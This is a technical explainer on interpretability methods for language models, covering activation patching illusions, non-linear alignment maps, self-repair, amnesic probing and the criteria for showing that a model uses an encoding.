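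I think the whole-activation patch is the best evidence for an illusion. If the model normally relied on the trained direction in the MLP, replacing the entire activation should have changed the answer too. The MLP could still contain two signals that almost exactly cancel, with the patch along the trained direction disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues say they can't exclude this but consider it unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP that lies between two communicating components.

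### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search rotates the activations before it replaces some of the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens when any invertible function φ can replace the rotation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(M φ(h_source) + (I − M) φ(h_target))

M again selects the coordinates to replace. Researchers who find such a map, and see the predicted answers, often conclude that the network implements a particular algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable φ exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

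1. The possible inputs can be counted, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every text produces a different activation, φ can identify the text from its activation. If every answer can be produced by at least one activation, φ⁻¹ can supply one that produces the answer the algorithm prescribes. The map then does the computation, much as a large enough probe can learn a task that the model can't do.

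The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues did learn such maps, using sentences like those about Mary and John and an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. With an eight-layer neural network as φ, interventions on Pythia-410M almost always produced the answers the algorithm predicted. This was true at every stage of training, and even before training, when the model's weights were random. The maps also worked for models of 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. The researchers tested the maps on examples outside their training set, so memorisation can't explain the success.

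With linear maps, the fit improved as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. So the restriction to linear maps gives the claim some content. But it also assumes that networks encode information linearly, and it will miss anything they encode in another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits poorly and a complex one that fits well.

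Whichever map researchers choose, it helps to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success in the trained model is no evidence about what training produced. It also helps to test on new names and sentence forms, and to limit the number of coordinates the patch can replace. None of these restrictions excludes the diagonal patch, which is linear and needs only one dimension.

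### Responding to a direction and normally reading it

Steering can show that later layers respond to a direction, but not that the model normally uses it. In the two-number example, the later layers respond to the second number, but that number is always 0 in ordinary texts. The experiments that corrected wrong answers by steering have the same limit.

A successful edit to a model's weights is also poor evidence of where a fact was stored. One well-known method changes a fact by altering a single MLP, and earlier work had found that it succeeds even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, such an edit has nearly the same effect as intervening along one direction that relies on the ignored dimensions.

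To establish normal reading, researchers need evidence from both unedited and edited runs. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why neither is enough alone. They trained small language models to report the strength of one of their own neurons. After ordinary training on the correct values, the reports correlated well with the neuron's natural strength on new texts. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during a run, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate the value from other signals that correlate with it.

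A model could also fail in the opposite way, by reporting inserted values but not natural ones, in which case it might only be detecting that something is abnormal. Tang, Kim and colleagues therefore require success on both tests. When they also trained the models on inserted values, the models' reports followed replacements much better and remained accurate on natural values.

### Copies and backups that hide an effect

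A model with two copies of a binding can lose either and still answer correctly. To use invented numbers again, suppose each copy adds 3 to the lead of "Alice" and the rest of the model subtracts 1. In a second model, the first copy still adds 3, but the other is a backup that adds nothing until the first is removed, and then adds 2.9.

| Removed | Lead with two active copies | Lead with one copy and a backup |
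|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |
| First copy | 0 + 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 + 2.9 − 1 = 1.9 |
| Second copy | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 | 3 + 0 − 1 = 2 |
| Both | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

Removing any single copy leaves the answer unchanged in both models, so an experimenter who counts only right answers would conclude that every copy is unnecessary. The logits show that the first model has two active copies, because removing one reduces the right answer's lead from 5 to 2. They barely show the backup arrangement in the other model, where removing the only active copy reduces the lead by just 0.1.

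Researchers call the second arrangement self-repair. *The Hydra Effect*, a 2023 paper by McGrath and colleagues that Makelov and colleagues cite, found that later components in language models can become active when an earlier one is removed. When this happens, patching misses the earlier component's contribution. GPT-2 Small, for example, has backup heads for copying names. Self-repair may also explain why the model in the box task kept some of its accuracy without the heads that fetch objects.

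Removing both copies exposes the dependence in both models, provided the experimenter knows where both are. The experimenter can also remove only the first copy while holding later components at their original outputs, as in path patching. The backup then stays at 0 and the lead falls to −1.

Replacing a copy can also reveal more than removing it. If the first copy marks Bob rather than Alice as tall, it adds −3 instead of 3. With two active copies, the lead becomes −3 + 3 − 1 = −1, and the answer changes. In the backup model, the lead becomes −4 if the backup stays inactive while the first copy carries some signal. Whether a real backup head would stay inactive depends on what activates it.

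### Removing information by projection

Sometimes researchers want to remove a piece of information wherever it lies in an activation, without choosing a replacement. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used a method for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until linear probes failed. Then they checked whether the model did its task worse. With a probe direction ŵ of length 1, each removal is

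h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

This operation erased the remove tag in the box task. For h = (3, 4) and ŵ = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

Removing any direction from a model's activations can lower its accuracy, so researchers usually also test the effect of removing the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls by 10 points in both cases, the drop is not evidence that the model used the property. But this control is limited because a probe's direction may contain far more of an activation's squared length than a random direction does. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a random direction contains on average one five-thousandth of it. A fairer control would remove a direction that contains as much of the squared length as the probe's but encodes something irrelevant to the task.

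Projection removes too much if other information shares the direction. For example, if a probe for height partly reads order of mention, projection could lower the score on "Who is tall?" by removing information about order. Projection can also move an activation outside its ordinary range. If the activation's coordinate along ŵ is 8 for "tall" and 6 for "short", setting it to 0 creates a value that no text would produce. Setting it to the average, 7, avoids this.

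Erasing the directions a probe uses removes too little if the same information also lies in other directions. A probe may use only one copy of the information, so amnesic probing repeatedly trains a new probe and erases its directions. Even then, a later MLP might recover the information from a non-linear pattern, or an attention head might read it from another token. Training a non-linear probe on the edited activations can check for the first possibility, and patching the activations at the other token can check for the second.

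### Demographic groups and puzzles

The gap between decoding and use also appears outside entity tracking. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared how a language model's activations arrange demographic groups with how those groups differ in real survey data. The correlation reached 0.63 for political and socio-economic groups but was weak for combinations of race and religion. How closely the two matched did not predict whether the model used the information. The clearest causal effect of any single layer was for a type of group the model encoded poorly, while the type it encoded best had no single-layer effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

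Replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error overall. The identity therefore had little effect on the output by any route, so researchers could not expect a large effect from editing one layer. By contrast, exchanging Alice's and Bob's traits in the text reverses the right answer to "Who is tall?", so something in the model must carry that difference to the output whenever it answers correctly. *Encoding Without Influence* (Sharma and Le, 2026) likewise distinguishes how language models represent demographic information from its causal effect.

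Models do use demographic information in some tasks. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that models infer users' demographics from context and that these inferences affect the careers and activities they recommend. Shan and Mueller (2026) removed selected features from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. This reduced stereotyped associations between professions and race or gender, but the model recognised the demographic associations of names as accurately as before. The removal affected one task but not the other, which is close to the pattern in the four questions about the list of people.

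The other comparison involves a puzzle solver with 27 million parameters, which isn't a language model. It repeatedly updates two internal states, one more often than the other, until it outputs a solution. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained linear probes on both states. Probes on the slower state detected broken Sudoku rules with 88% accuracy and valid maze paths with 96%. Removing the probes' directions hurt performance no more than removing random directions.

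The states themselves were important, since setting the slower one to zero at every step lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. In the mazes, probes could read the path from both states, but patching them had very different effects. Inserting the faster state from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards, while inserting the slower one had little effect until the last step.

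Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the activations. They found similar results with a sparse autoencoder, where removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. That fits their conclusion, but the most active features may not be the most influential. In the probe experiment, removing a probe's direction from the 512-dimensional state could leave other directions from which the model can still tell that a row breaks the rules. The probe experiment is therefore good evidence that the solver doesn't depend on the removed directions, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use the information.

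### Tests for "used" and "not used"

To say that a model uses an encoding of who is tall when it answers a question, researchers would need the following results together:

1. Changing who is tall in the text changes the answer.
2. Replacing the encoding with one from another ordinary text changes the answer to the predicted one, including for names and wordings that played no part in finding the encoding.
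3. Neither an equally large edit in an unrelated direction nor the same search in an untrained network achieves this.
4. A patch of the whole activation at the same place agrees with the patch of the subspace, or path patching identifies the components that write the encoding and those that read it.
5. In unedited runs, the encoding predicts the model's answers, including wrong ones.

The exchange of binding tags, with its random-vector control, comes close to this standard for simple lookups.

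"Not used" needs different evidence, because a failed edit has so many possible causes:

1. The same edit changes the answer to another question about the same text, which shows that it reaches information the model can use.
2. If the edit was meant to remove the information, new probes, including non-linear ones, can't recover it.
3. The answer still doesn't change when researchers edit or block the other copies and prevent later components from compensating.
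4. The measurement is precise enough to exclude an effect that would matter.

The prior-entity results approximately meet the first of these conditions, since a similar patch changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" For "Who is tall?", the experiment that blocks attention to Alice's own sentence would meet the third condition.

For the fourth, we can compare the patch's effect with the effect of changing the text itself. Suppose that swapping Alice's and Bob's traits in the text moves the lead of "Alice" from 5 to −5, a change of 10 logits. If a patch at Bob's tokens moves the lead by 0.1, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 0.5, the patch accounts for at most about 5% of that change. An interval from −4 to 4 would also include zero, but the patch could then account for as much as 40%.
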